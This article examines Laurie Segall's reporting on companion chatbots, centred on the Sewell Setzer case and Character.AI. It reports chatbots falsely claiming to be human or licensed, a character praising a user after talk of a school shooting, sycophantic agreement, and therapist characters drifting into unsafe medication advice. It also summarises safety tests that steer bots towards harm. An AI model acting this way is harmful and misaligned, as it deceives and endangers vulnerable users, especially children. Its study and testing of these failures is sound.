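# Laurie Segall's reporting on Character.AI and the harms of AI companion chatbots

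## Segall's career and her earlier reporting on technology and intimacy

Laurie Segall is an American technology journalist who worked at CNN for about a decade and now runs a media company, Mostly Human. In October 2024 she published an interview with Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI. The interview drew international attention to companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing relationships, such as friendship or romance, rather than for tasks. Segall already had experience with chatbots. In 2017 she had reported on one that imitated a dead man, and she had later kept a companion chatbot on her own phone and told it about her days.

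Character.AI, an app from the company Character Technologies, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional, historical or invented characters. Users make most of these characters themselves, without programming, by giving each one a name and a short description of who it is and how it talks. Depending on the description, the same software can play a dragon, a dead president or a devoted girlfriend. To start a conversation, a user picks an existing character or makes a new one and types a message, much as in any messaging app. A language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce plausible next words, then uses the description and the conversation so far to generate a reply in the character's manner.

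### From startup reporter to critic of the founders

Segall began covering technology in 2009 as a junior employee at CNN, when the founders she wanted to interview were barely newsworthy. In a 2022 conversation on Reboot, a podcast from executive coach Jerry Colonna's company, she recalled paying her own way to the South by Southwest festival, passing herself off as a producer while still a production assistant, and later writing her own job description as a startup reporter. She said in Downtown's *CNN's Erica Fink & Laurie Segall* that some of her first on-camera interviews were with the founders of Twitter, Instagram and Uber. She liked them because they were oddballs who refused to accept the way things worked.

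By 2018, tech founders once seen as oddballs ran some of the most powerful companies in the world. That year the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made no public appearance for days. Segall messaged him on Facebook that he had a responsibility as a leader to speak. She followed up with his head of public relations and got an interview, in which he apologised on camera.

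The same demand appears in her account of her memoir, *Special Characters: My Adventures with Tech's Titans and Misfits* (2022). She told Colonna that the founders she met after the financial crisis were dreamers with a utopian picture of the future. Their products then changed the lives of people who had no part in the dream, and the human questions got lost. On this view, founders owe the public an explanation in person, and a reporter's job is to go and get it. She also had a more personal reason to write the book. She wanted it on record that she had fought for an interview with Facebook, because a *Wired* article on the company's crisis had described her as a reporter "summoned" to its campus. Kevin Canfield's review in the *San Francisco Chronicle* called the book "a candid account of tech's evolution in the 2010s" and a relatable self-portrait.

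There is a tension here that the memoir's argument does not remove. Segall could reach Zuckerberg partly because the two had friends in common, and she had given several founders their first television exposure. That closeness gave her access that other reporters lacked, and it also means that she helped to build the reputations she later questioned. (Colonna, for his part, is a friend of hers and said so at the start of their conversation, so he was unlikely to press the point.)

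### The griefbot and the "Laurie bot"

In March 2017 CNN released *Mostly Human* on its streaming service. Segall created and hosted the six-part series, which she made with the producer Erica Fink. One episode is about smartphone addiction and the people who try to hook users. Others cover mental illness among founders, the leak of customers' names from the adultery site Ashley Madison, a British hacker who joined ISIS, love and sex with robots, and death.

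The episode on death, "Dead, IRL", opens with a woman texting a man named Roman. According to *Just how human is “mostly human?”* (2017), an account of the episode in the student newspaper ZU News, she asks whether they will ever meet, and he answers "Next week JK" (just kidding). She laughs and explains that the joke is darker than it looks because Roman is dead.

Roman Mazurenko, a tech entrepreneur in his early thirties, was killed by a car in Moscow in November 2015. His friend Eugenia Kuyda had spent two years on an AI startup that, according to the Bay Area radio station KALW (2025), had worked on a chatbot that recommended restaurants. In the days after his death, she reread thousands of messages the two had exchanged since 2008. Sisto's *Chatting With the Dead* recounts that Mazurenko's mild dyslexia and stock of odd phrases made his writing easy to recognise. Kuyda and a developer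 on her team used his texts, tweets and Facebook posts to build a griefbot, a chatbot that imitates a dead person based on the messages they left. The software picked up his vocabulary, tone and expressions and used them to answer questions he had never heard.

Segall had several long conversations with the griefbot. In CNNMoney's *Dead, IRL*, the article she wrote to go with the episode, she reports learning that Mazurenko was lonely, that he had felt hopeless about work at times and that he shared her taste in music. She knew nobody was there, but she writes that the interaction unsettled her in a way that old texts from a dead friend would not have, because "it feels like there's someone on the other end of the line." Mazurenko's friends wrote to the griefbot to thank him and say they missed him, and Kuyda thought many of them needed the closure.

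Then Segall had one made of herself. She compiled years of private conversations with people close to her, leaving nothing out, and Kuyda added her Twitter and Facebook accounts. A couple of weeks later, Kuyda introduced her to the "Laurie bot". It answered in quick bursts, as she does, and expressed love for the musical *Hamilton*. It was also crude and combative, made sexual comments, and wrote about her fear of being alone. When Kuyda questioned it, it pushed back. When asked about the meaning of life, it gave an answer that Segall traced to a funny, private exchange from years before. Out of context, the answer was a poor way to be remembered. Segall decided not to release the bot.

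The Laurie bot troubled Segall in two ways. Some of what it produced was wrong about her, and she worried that people would still mistake it for her. Some of it was accurate, which troubled her as much, because she had written those words for one person and couldn't control who would read them next. Better software would fix the first problem but make the second worse. At the top of her article, she asked whether anyone would want a digital version of themselves talking to their loved ones if they could not control what it said, and by the end her own answer was no.

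She also asked Kuyda how it felt to have brought a friend back. Kuyda said the main lesson, which she drew from reading what Mazurenko's friends wrote to the griefbot, was "how lonely we are". People had confided in it even though they knew it was a program. This is the earliest point in Segall's work where the users' messages matter more than the chatbot's.

We can't tell from this episode whether the griefbot helped them. The evidence of comfort is Kuyda's report about people who knew the dead man and chose to write. A psychology student interviewed by ZU News thought a griefbot would keep a mourner in denial, which is a reasonable worry, but she offered it as an opinion and cited no cases. James Norris, the founder of a service for leaving messages after one's death, told Segall that there is no right or wrong way to grieve. Segall also interviewed the Facebook manager responsible for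 dead users' accounts, whose approach contrasts with the griefbot. Her team sent no notifications urging people to name someone to look after their account, and it kept the word "death" out of the settings, for fear of being pushy.

The episode on robots went further, with a Frenchwoman named Lilly who had built a robot, slept beside it and wanted to marry it. Segall and Fink filmed the engagement party. By Segall's account, Lilly loved the robot because it was safe and would never cheat or lie. *CNN’s ‘Mostly Human’ Takes an Unsettling Look at Technology and Human Nature* (2017), a review from the Catholic media organisation Word on Fire, quotes Lilly as saying that when something goes wrong with a robot, "we know it is a problem with the script or code." The reviewer found the series sharp and well crafted but darker than its friendly host probably intended, with bright spots that never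 last. The reviewer concluded that even if technology is neutral, its users are not, and that loneliness and temptation existed before the gadgets. That is a fair objection to any story that starts with a product, but it applies less well to Lilly, who valued the robot because it lacked human faults.

### Replika and "First Contact"

Kuyda's work on griefbots led to Replika, an app that gives its user a chatbot to befriend. Around the time of the CNN episode, Krynsky noted in *CNN Special on Digital Legacy* that Replika had just come out for the iPhone. Replika did not imitate the dead man, but its users could confide in it, as his friends had in the griefbot.

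Segall left CNN in February 2019 and that December launched a company, Dot Dot Dot, with Derek Dodge. Its first series was the podcast *First Contact*, whose early episodes covered dating bots, online privacy and artificial empathy, meaning software that responds as if it understood a person's feelings. For one episode, *Alone Together*, she used a Replika chatbot named Mike. The episode notes describe her taking Mike on walks and telling it about her day. It checked in on her and detected when she felt stressed, and it seemed real to her until, at some point, it no longer did. The notes attribute the problem to nobody being able to control what an AI will do, which was also her complaint about the Laurie bot.

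In the same episode, Segall interviewed Kuyda about Replika's 7 million users and the ethical problems, and spoke to a user who said the app had helped her through dark times. Segall typically tries a product herself, then finds one person whose life it has changed, and only then turns to the maker. This method works well for showing how a companion chatbot comes to feel like company, which is hard to convey from the outside. But one user's gratitude and one journalist's bad experience with Mike are little evidence of how common such experiences are.

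Other reporters who tried it got similar results. A KALW reporter opened a Replika account while someone she loved was bedridden and near the end of life. The chatbot, which she named Drift, began by asking whether the reporter missed the woman, who was still alive. Drift apologised for misreading the situation and continued in the same tender tone. Its opening question was a guess that would have been right for many users, and those users could easily mistake it for insight.

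The podcast released no episodes for more than five years after the autumn of 2020. During that time, Segall's company made shows and books, tried a network devoted to crypto and the metaverse in 2022, and took the name Mostly Human Media in 2023. Swant's *Technology Is Outpacing the News Cycle* says she left television because the stories she wanted to tell did not always fit its formats and timelines. The podcast returned as *Mostly Human* on March 26, 2026, on *First Contact*'s old feed, and the company relaunched around it that spring. The first full episode was about parents and AI.

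Her stated purpose had changed in the meantime. When she started Dot Dot Dot, she wanted people to finish an episode "not sure how to feel about it", in words that Talking Biz News reprinted. The announcement from Mostly Human (2026) promises listeners "a sense of agency over fear", along with first-hand experiments and investigations into the darker corners of the internet. She had always done such experiments, but the promise of agency implies that she wants her audience to act. Her reporting on sexual images had begun moving toward that aim before her reporting on chatbots did.

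### From revenge porn to deepfakes

In 2015 Segall wrote and hosted *Revenge Porn: The War on Women*, a CNNMoney documentary about people whose intimate pictures had appeared online without their consent. She told Colonna that she had to knock on executives' doors to get the subject covered at all. She told Downtown in 2017 that she was prouder of the documentary than of any of her other riskier assignments. While making it, she phoned a hacker who had broken into a teenager's Facebook page, taken private photos and sold them to a website, and she got him to explain why. He later went to jail. Cablefax's *2016 Gracie Awards Winners* lists the documentary as a winner for original online programming. Segall has said that it led to many changes, but she did not specify them.

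A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording, made with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Making one doesn't require a hacker, because an ordinary portrait is enough to start from. In February 2024 Segall discussed the problem with Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who had drafted a model law against the older kind of abuse, which used real pictures.

For *My Deepfake Relationship with Mark Zuckerberg*, Segall returned to using herself as the test case. She used an invented relationship with Zuckerberg to introduce a film about the future of disinformation, which won a Webby Award in 2025 for social video on news and politics. Zuckerberg was a good choice because a fake is harder to dismiss when it resembles something true, and real footage of the two in conversation already existed from her years at CNN.

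The largest of these projects, *Searching for Mr. Deepfakes*, took three years and follows Segall's hunt for the anonymous operator of one of the biggest websites for sexual deepfakes. She worked with other investigators and ethical hackers (Tubefilter, 2026), and the series includes people whose faces were used in such videos. The search led to Markham, Ontario, where she confronted the site's owner. Griffith (2026) credits the investigation with helping to shut down the site in 2025, a year before the series came out.

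Segall made the series with Paris Hilton's production company, 11:11 Media, and released it on TikTok on May 27, 2026, as 14 vertical videos of one to five minutes each, about 40 minutes in total. She told Press Gazette that the platform suited a story in which one discovery leads to the next. It also reached viewers who would not have watched a long documentary. Hilton has herself been a target of the technology. In *Taking down my deepfakes isn’t enough*, Hilton (2026) writes that she has found more than 105,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of herself with the help of the company Loti, and that more than 74,000 of them are gone. She is chief advocacy officer of Loti, which sells this kind of search to the public, so she has an interest in the matter beyond her own case. Her figures are not very favorable to the product, though, since roughly three in ten of the fakes she found were still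 up despite professional help and a great deal of money.

Hilton concludes that victims should not have to clean up after deepfakes. Landers (2026) reported in *Paris Hilton pushes for law against deepfakes* that she lobbied on Capitol Hill in November 2026 for the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue those responsible. The Senate had passed the bill unanimously in January, and Hilton was still urging the House to pass it.

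## The interview with Megan Garcia and the tests of Character.AI

The Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, introduced Segall to Megan Garcia. Segall already knew the organisation, whose podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, had run her conversation with Mary Anne Franks about deepfakes earlier in 2024. She mentioned the introduction to the Center's co-founder, Tristan Harris, in Mostly Human's *AI Wants to Be Your Friend. That’s the Problem* (2026), an episode of her own podcast. Harris replied that his team had also served as expert advisers in the case.

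Garcia is a lawyer. After her son's death in February 2024 she spent two months going through his digital life, and in May she contacted Meetali Jain, the director of the Tech Justice Law Project, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026). The lawsuit followed in October. *The New York Times* reported the case on October 23, and a day later the Center's podcast carried Segall's full interview with Garcia, along with a conversation between Segall and Aza Raskin, another of the Center's co-founders. The episode description, in Center for Humane Technology's *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024), presents Segall as a journalist who had followed the case "for months", so she was at work on it well before the public heard of it. (In her 2026 retelling she places the introduction in October 2024, which is more likely the month of release.)

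The interview was also the first episode of Segall's new show, *Dear Tomorrow*. The Center for Humane Technology recommended it to listeners, and Mostly Human Media titled the video "Grieving Mother: AI was the stranger in my home". Segall was about five months pregnant with a son when she recorded it. She has said that her pregnancy made the story feel personal, and that at the time nobody was talking about what empathetic chatbots could do to children.

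### What Sewell's messages show

*A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), an article for *The New York Times Magazine*, gives the most detailed account of those months. Barron spent three days talking with Garcia and drew on Sewell's journal and on chat records, some of them previously unreported. The records are incomplete because Garcia recovered only some of her son's exchanges.

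Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after his 14th birthday. He tried several characters, including a teacher that took part in sexual role-play and a therapist. He told the therapist character that nobody loved him. By the summer he was talking mostly to one character, based on Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. They chatted almost daily, and many of the conversations were sexually explicit. He told the character that he was falling in love, and it replied in similar terms.

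His life outside the app changed over the same period. He quit basketball that summer. At the end of August, the day after a very long session on the app, he fell asleep in class and got his first demerit. He got two more in September and seven in October. He paid $9.99 a month for extra features on the app with a debit card his parents had given him for snacks.

His parents had his passcode, limited his screen time and linked his Apple account to his mother's email. When they grew worried, they searched the social media on his phone and found nothing alarming. They also sent him to a therapist, who recommended less time on social media, but neither the therapist nor his parents knew to look for Character.AI.

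Sewell brought up suicide with more than one character. In September 2023, a character called "Are-you-feeling-okay" pleaded with him and suggested that he talk to family or friends, or contact a hotline. He replied that it didn't understand. That winter he also brought up suicide with Daenerys. The character tried to dissuade him when he used explicit words, but urged him to come when he wrote about "coming home" to her. Their last exchange, just before he died, was also about coming home.

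Character.AI's founders had earlier built a chatbot called Meena at Google, where their team ran into the same weakness. A former employee told Barron that the team could get Meena to respond correctly when someone spoke openly about suicide. But people in distress often speak indirectly, and the team found those messages much harder to handle.

Segall's 2026 summary of the records made the chatbot's responses sound worse than they were. She told Harris that when Sewell talked about ending his life, the chatbot asked how he would do it instead of trying to get him to a human. The Daenerys chatbot did ask whether he had a plan, but it also expressed dismay, and a different character directed him to people who could help. The full record still doesn't excuse the product, because a safeguard that depends on a 14-year-old choosing the right words will fail when he chooses others. But this failure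 differs from the one Segall described and needs a different fix.

Garcia at first thought her son's attachment to Daenerys was a screen addiction. In February 2024, after more trouble at school, she and Sewell's father took his phone away until the end of the school year. In the journal he kept while he was without it, he wrote that he was detaching from "reality" and that Dany was waiting for him. After reading this, Garcia came to believe that he had been grieving, and that by taking the phone she had unknowingly cut him off from someone he loved. The journal supports her interpretation, but it can't establish how much the separation contributed to his death.

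Garcia's lawyers allege more than the records or her interpretation can establish. They argue that the app's design was defective, led to "addictive, unhealthy and life-threatening behaviors" and caused Sewell's death. According to The Week's *Your therapist, the chatbot*, they also allege that when he doubted whether a plan would work, the character told him that was not a good reason to hold back. Barron does not quote that exchange. The character's reply would be the most damaging message in the case, because it would have encouraged him after he had spoken openly about a plan.

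### A psychologist and a school bully

While researching the story, Segall and her colleagues tried Character.AI. They began a conversation with a psychologist character and told it that they knew it wasn't real. It kept answering that it was a real, licensed therapist. A small disclaimer at the bottom of the screen stated that everything the characters said was made up. Segall wondered how a 14- or 15-year-old would react to a therapist that contradicted the disclaimer.

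They also tried a school bully character, which insulted its user as its role required. To see how it would respond, Segall told it she was thinking about bringing a gun to school. The character told her not to, but by her account, about four messages later it told her she was really brave.

She gave this account in Mostly Human's May 2026 episode, about a year and a half after the interview. She estimated the number of messages and quoted only a line or two from each conversation. A listener can't tell how hard she pushed the bully character between the quoted lines, or whether "brave" referred to the gun or to something else she had written. These gaps matter a good deal for the school bully test but much less for the psychologist test, where the only finding is the false claim itself.

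The two conversations also went wrong in different ways. The psychologist character stuck to its role when Segall challenged its claim, while the bully character gave in when she pushed it towards a dangerous idea. Segall explained the bully's change by saying that these systems go in the direction the user wants, but that cannot explain why the psychologist repeatedly contradicted its users. A company could easily fix one of these problems and leave the other in place.

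Steering a chatbot towards trouble is a normal way to test it. Morgan Sung, a reporter for KQED, told her listeners that she wanted to get around the safety measures of a character based on the werewolf Jacob Black from *Twilight*, and asked it for drugs. This kind of test can prove that a failure is possible, which is worth knowing about a product open to 13-year-olds even if the failure is rare. But the test can't show how often an ordinary user would run into the failure, and reporters naturally retell the conversations that alarmed them. Segall introduced the school bully as one of the most alarming examples.

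### Larger tests

In September 2025 two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a much bigger test, *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*. Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. (The 12-year-old's account gave her age as 13, the minimum, but she told every character that she was 12.) For each child, they picked ten characters that might appeal to him or her, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions, and talked to each character for 15 minutes. They dropped the characters that gave only perfunctory replies and had further conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the other 26.

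The researchers counted 669 harmful interactions over about 50 hours, or roughly one every five minutes. They counted each harmful reply once, however many sentences it contained. They classified 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation (which included false claims to be human), 98 as violence and harm to self or others, 58 as mental health risks, and 44 as racism and hate speech.

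Some of the conversations closely resemble Segall's. A character presented as an autism therapist claimed to a supposed 13-year-old to be a real person with years of training. When a supposed 15-year-old told a character based on the American football player Patrick Mahomes that he wanted to take his gun to school, the character answered that it "might be a bad look". The boy added that his father wanted to shoot up the factory that had fired him, and the character called this understandable.

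The rate of one every five minutes describes what a curious child might encounter with forthcoming characters when the conversation turns risky. It is not a rate for all teenage use of the app. After a first round of 12 and a half hours, the researchers spent the rest of their time, about three-quarters of the total, on characters they had kept because they were forthcoming. The researchers also raised sensitive topics in some conversations, while the characters did so in others. But ParentsTogether Action found the same kinds of failure across many characters, so Segall's two are hard to dismiss as flukes.

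*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) covers fewer characters in more depth. The report, written for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, examines four therapist characters and one psychiatrist, all among the most used of their kind on Character.AI. One researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressants, and had a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

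One of the five falsely claimed to be licensed, and all five said the conversation was confidential, which it was not. Two eventually produced a plan for coming off the medication. The change was gradual. At the 48th message, one therapist character asked whether the user had talked to a doctor about the drug. About 20 messages later, it still recommended a doctor's guidance. After another 29, it offered its own plan, and later it told the user to forget the professional advice for a moment. This is the pattern Segall described with the school bully, and the report prints the messages so readers can check it. Hengesbach and Winters call their test an investigation of what such conversations can look like, not a comprehensive review. In the Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026), the tester recalls watching the characters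 respond to mental health concerns with excessive flattery.

By then Character.AI had made its warnings clearer. The tester's account in the AI Incident Database describes labels at the top and bottom of the conversation page, including a warning at the top that users were not talking to a real person or a licensed professional. Earlier, when Taylor Owen interviewed Garcia for Machines Like Us' *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?* (2025), the company responded with a statement listing its disclaimers, its notices about time spent on the app and its planned parental controls. It introduced a weekly activity report for parents in March 2025. ParentsTogether Action found that teenagers had to look for this option because it was not part of setting up an account.

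There is some evidence that the characters themselves have become safer. In October 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) described conversations from 2025 that Kentucky's attorney general cites in a suit against the company. Oberoi tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and could not. But a reporter's handful of conversations is weak evidence about millions of others, whether or not it produces a bad answer.

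Characters that falsely claimed to be human were still easy to find a few weeks later. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips, a law professor at the University of Leicester, describes asking characters on several apps whether they were human. On Character.AI, a time traveller said yes on November 2, 2026, and a character playing Oscar Wilde said on November 7 that he was "quite human". She got similar answers on some rival apps, though the chatbot Pi replied that it was an AI. These examples are weaker than Segall's psychologist. Most people who question Oscar Wilde expect him to stay in character, and nobody will trust his medical advice because they think he is licensed. Her examples do show that a user who asks directly whether a chatbot is human may still get a false answer.

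Other companies' chatbots also have problems with violence. In March 2026, Futurism reported on tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online harms, in which nine of ten mainstream chatbots failed to reliably discourage users who were planning attacks. The ten included general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Segall's school bully was thus an early example of a fault that is widespread among chatbots.

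### The limits of the evidence

Nobody seems to have published a criticism of how Segall handled the Garcia story. The objections here concern the limits of the evidence, and they apply to much of the reporting on the case.

One limitation of Segall's reporting concerns her sources. The Center for Humane Technology introduced her to Garcia, advised on the lawsuit and broadcast the interview. Two weeks later it released *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), in which Harris interviewed Jain, by then one of Garcia's lead lawyers, alongside the Center's policy director. The Center's description of Segall's episode states as fact that chatbots "abused and manipulated" Sewell, which the lawyers still had to prove. When Segall returned to the case in 2026, Harris was her only guest. The Financial Times, by contrast, made a podcast episode with both Garcia and Character.AI's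 chief executive.

None of this casts doubt on the messages, because the police found the last conversation on Sewell's phone before any campaigner was involved, and Barron reported on the records separately. The Center's influence matters more for the explanation that Segall's audience heard, which emphasized the product's design far more than anything else in Sewell's life. Segall raised the introduction herself on air, and Harris disclosed his team's advisory role in his reply. Segall does not appear to have answered the objection beyond that.

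Another objection is that Sewell reportedly knew that Daenerys was not a person. If so, the false claims to be human that Segall found are still alarming, but they explain little about his death, and a clearer label might not have saved him. But he wrote in his journal about Daenerys as though she were real and about "shifting" to her world, so he may have known in April 2023 that she was not a person and no longer believed it by the following February. People can also become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is. Roman Mazurenko's friends confided in his griefbot even though they knew it was a program.

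The most serious limit is that one case cannot establish cause. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, a critique of the comedian John Oliver, makes the general point. It argues that coverage is already full of talk of "suicide machines", although suicide is a complex social problem that has long confounded prevention experts. Sewell was also in trouble at school, had withdrawn from sport and family life, and had just lost his phone. Heavy use of the app may have caused some of this, he may have turned to the app because he was already unhappy, or both. The messages show that the character deepened his attachment and, at the end, encouraged the wish he had expressed in coded language, but they can't show what he would have done without it.

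Jain told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that about 250 people had contacted her organisation since Garcia did, over harms they attribute to chatbots, from lost sleep and emotional dependency to suicide. That is too many to dismiss, but these people already blamed a chatbot and were looking for a lawyer. We can't use their number to estimate how many users are harmed, or how many of those would have been well without the app.

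## How Segall says companion chatbots create dependence

On her 2026 podcast, Segall and her guests developed an explanation of how people come to depend on companion chatbots. It starts with her view that people want to be seen and heard. Tristan Harris, her guest on May 7, added that companies exploit this wish by making chatbots seem human and by borrowing characters that users already love. Segall argues that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user and follow wherever the user leads, keeps people coming back and narrows their view of the world. Harris said companies build such chatbots because they compete for engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, and for conversations that can train better models.

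### Wanting to be seen

Segall learned from years of interviewing that people want someone to witness their lives, and that saying private things aloud can itself be healing. She applied this to herself in the May 7 episode of Mostly Human, saying that she talks to ChatGPT "all the time", including about her business and a relative's serious illness, and that her husband calls it the third in their relationship. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but according to testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), it counts as a companion whenever people turn to it for emotional support.

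Experiments support her starting point. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. The findings also help the chatbots' makers, because they mean the comfort is real, at least over the week that one of the experiments lasted.

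Some people become attached to chatbots unintentionally. For Mostly Human's *My AI Boyfriend* (2026), Segall interviewed Pat Pataranutaporn, an assistant professor at MIT, and colleagues who had analysed posts from a Reddit community of about 27,000 people interested in relationships with chatbots. By Segall's account of the study, over 10% had developed feelings while using AI for practical tasks. Some wore wedding rings they had chosen with the chatbot's help. Members reported feeling less lonely, and one wrote of having a family, hobbies and a fulfilling job and still loving an AI. People who post in such a community are probably happier with their chatbots than most users, so their posts are a better guide to how these bonds form than to how they usually turn out.

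### Software that seems human

Harris explained attachment by asking whom a person wants to call after a good or bad day. He argued that AI companies compete to fill that role, and that anthropomorphic design, the use of features that make software seem human, helps them do it. Some chatbots show three dots that appear, vanish and return, as if someone had typed a message and reconsidered, or mention that they have just come back from dinner. Others claim to have a therapist's licence, as the psychologist character did in Segall's test. Character.AI also let children talk to characters they already felt close to, such as Princess Leia for a child who loves *Star Wars*.

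Noam Shazeer, the company's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, described the appeal in much the same way. In No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), he said that many people already followed characters on television or online, and could now get a reply from them. In a later conversation published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), he said it was "very important that the thing kind of feels human". Character.AI's intention to make its chatbots seem human is therefore not in dispute. Harris's further claim, that this makes people dependent, is harder to establish.

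Segall's visit to an AI dating café was mostly a counterexample. A companion startup had set up a pop-up bar in New York where guests put on headphones and had a drink while video-calling a chatbot. She picked one called John from a menu. It called her "baby" almost at once, turned her questions back on her and kept praising her smile. The next, Claire, described itself as "fully human" and replied "Caught me" when she objected. By the end she was craving human company. The evening is weak evidence about lonely people at home, because the bar was noisy, the connection was poor, and Segall was a happily married reporter on assignment. It does suggest that a human face and compliments are not enough by themselves to create dependence.

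In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang, Pataranutaporn and other researchers at MIT and OpenAI tested the effect of human-like voices more carefully. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging one. The engaging voice did not lead to the most dependence, although it should have if human-like features alone caused dependence. Both voices at first seemed to lead to less loneliness and dependence than text, but this advantage faded at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice.

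### Constant agreement

Segall worries at least as much about chatbots agreeing with users as about their humanlike manner. Social media already put people in filter bubbles, she told Harris, but with chatbots "we're only going to see versions of ourself". Harris said that when people state a belief aloud, they may learn from a listener's frown or squint that it sounded odd, which psychologists call reality checking. A chatbot that affirms everything removes that check, and Harris cited adults, some with doctorates, who had become convinced that they had solved climate change.

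A week later Pataranutaporn described how this could become a habit, which he calls "addictive intelligence". A user gets a kind of attention that people rarely give, gets used to it and then wants a more extreme form. Human relationships, in which people disagree and sometimes leave, become harder to tolerate. Segall uses the word "friction" for this difficulty, which relationships with chatbots lack. She asked how a young man whose AI girlfriend does whatever he says will react when a real person rejects him.

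Part of this argument has good experimental support. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, sycophancy caused these differences, which supports Segall's claims about narrowing and about users coming back. But the conversations were short, and willingness to use a program again is much weaker than dependence on it.

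Trust in a chatbot can also harm people who never use it. In Mostly Human's *AI Was My Stalker* (2026), Segall interviewed a 23-year-old under the pseudonym Zoe Patel. Sesame, an app with two voice companions named Maya and Miles, had told users that Patel had made its AI ethical or co-founded the company, though she had never worked on it. A stranger thanked her for what she had done for Maya, then contacted her best friend and claimed to have Patel's wallet. Patel feared that the stranger wanted her address. She took down her LinkedIn and Instagram accounts while looking for work.

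Patel thinks the underlying model, which came from Google, associated her South Asian name with science and used it too often in made-up stories. That is a guess, though other names kept recurring too. Google told her that the problem did not technically involve personal data, but she noticed soon afterwards that the model had stopped using her name. The case shows that a user's consent does not settle whether a companion is safe, since Patel had not consented to anything. The case is weaker evidence of dependence, because a few messages from strangers can't show how attached they were to Maya.

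When Segall called Maya on air, it immediately agreed that using the woman's identity was "really messed up", and in a second call it was eager to apologise. It also referred to a conversation the day before that never happened.

### From attention to attachment

Harris sees the same commercial forces behind companion chatbots as behind social media. Facebook and TikTok competed for a limited supply of attention, and each had to find stronger ways to keep people scrolling. He argues that AI companies now compete to be the one each person confides in. Segall said that people scroll social media for a dopamine hit, but that with AI "we scroll for intimacy".

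An investor's public case for Character.AI supports much of his account. Wang (2023), in *Investing in Character.AI*, explained why Andreessen Horowitz was leading a funding round and why she was joining the board. She praised conversation that captures and holds people's attention, and reported that users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform. The company fed their interactions back into its model, so more use would produce a better product. Harris described this loop as a danger, and Wang described it as an advantage over competitors. (Shazeer's own version of the two-hour figure was narrower. It covered people who sent a message that day, so it leaves out anyone who had lost interest.)

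Harris's claims about Google went beyond this evidence. He said that Google had spun Character.AI out because chatbots playing fictional characters to children were too risky for its brand, and that the children's conversations would then help Google build a more powerful model. Shazeer did tell Wang that large companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. But he and his co-founder left Google to start their own company, with money from other investors. In The Media Brain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, Anand calls the later agreement with Google "purely a backward-looking tech licensing deal". Anand has an obvious interest in saying so, but Harris gave no evidence that children's chats had gone to Google.

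Companion chatbots can also differ from social media in how they make money. A social network that sells advertising can earn something from every extra minute. Character.AI's first revenue came from its monthly subscription, which let users skip waiting rooms when its servers were busy. An extra hour from a subscriber adds to such a company's computing costs without adding revenue, so it needs people to renew. Pataranutaporn told Segall that the need to keep subscribers can encourage praise and pet names. At the café, guests had to buy tokens for longer or more flirtatious dates. Companies therefore still have an incentive to deepen users' bonds with chatbots, but their incentive to maximise hours depends more on how useful the conversations are as training data.

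Attachment also differs from attention in that people can be attached to a spouse, several friends and a chatbot at once, whereas an hour spent on one app can't be spent on another. Christopher, a married man whom Segall met at the café, said his weekly AI dates helped his marriage because he could unload his bad days on a chatbot instead of his wife. He was sure that AI could never replace her.

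A company's changes to its chatbot can be painful for people with a stronger bond to it. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, and the MIT researchers told Segall that users grieved. Pataranutaporn said that people who think they are dating a chatbot are really dating the company behind it, since the company's policies determine how the chatbot behaves. Social media has no close equivalent, because a network can change its feed without changing the friends people go there to see.

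Harris's evidence from child development is less convincing. He cited Romanian orphans who received food and shelter but little human care, and whose growth was badly stunted, as well as the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys with artificial mothers. The orphans and the monkeys lacked normal care from the start, whereas Sewell had parents and brothers. The question in his case is what a chatbot does to someone who already has people around him. Harlow's work better supports another of Harris's points, that an imitation can inspire real attachment, because the infants clung to a soft cloth figure even when a wire one supplied the milk.

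### "Replace your mom" and Zuckerberg's orders

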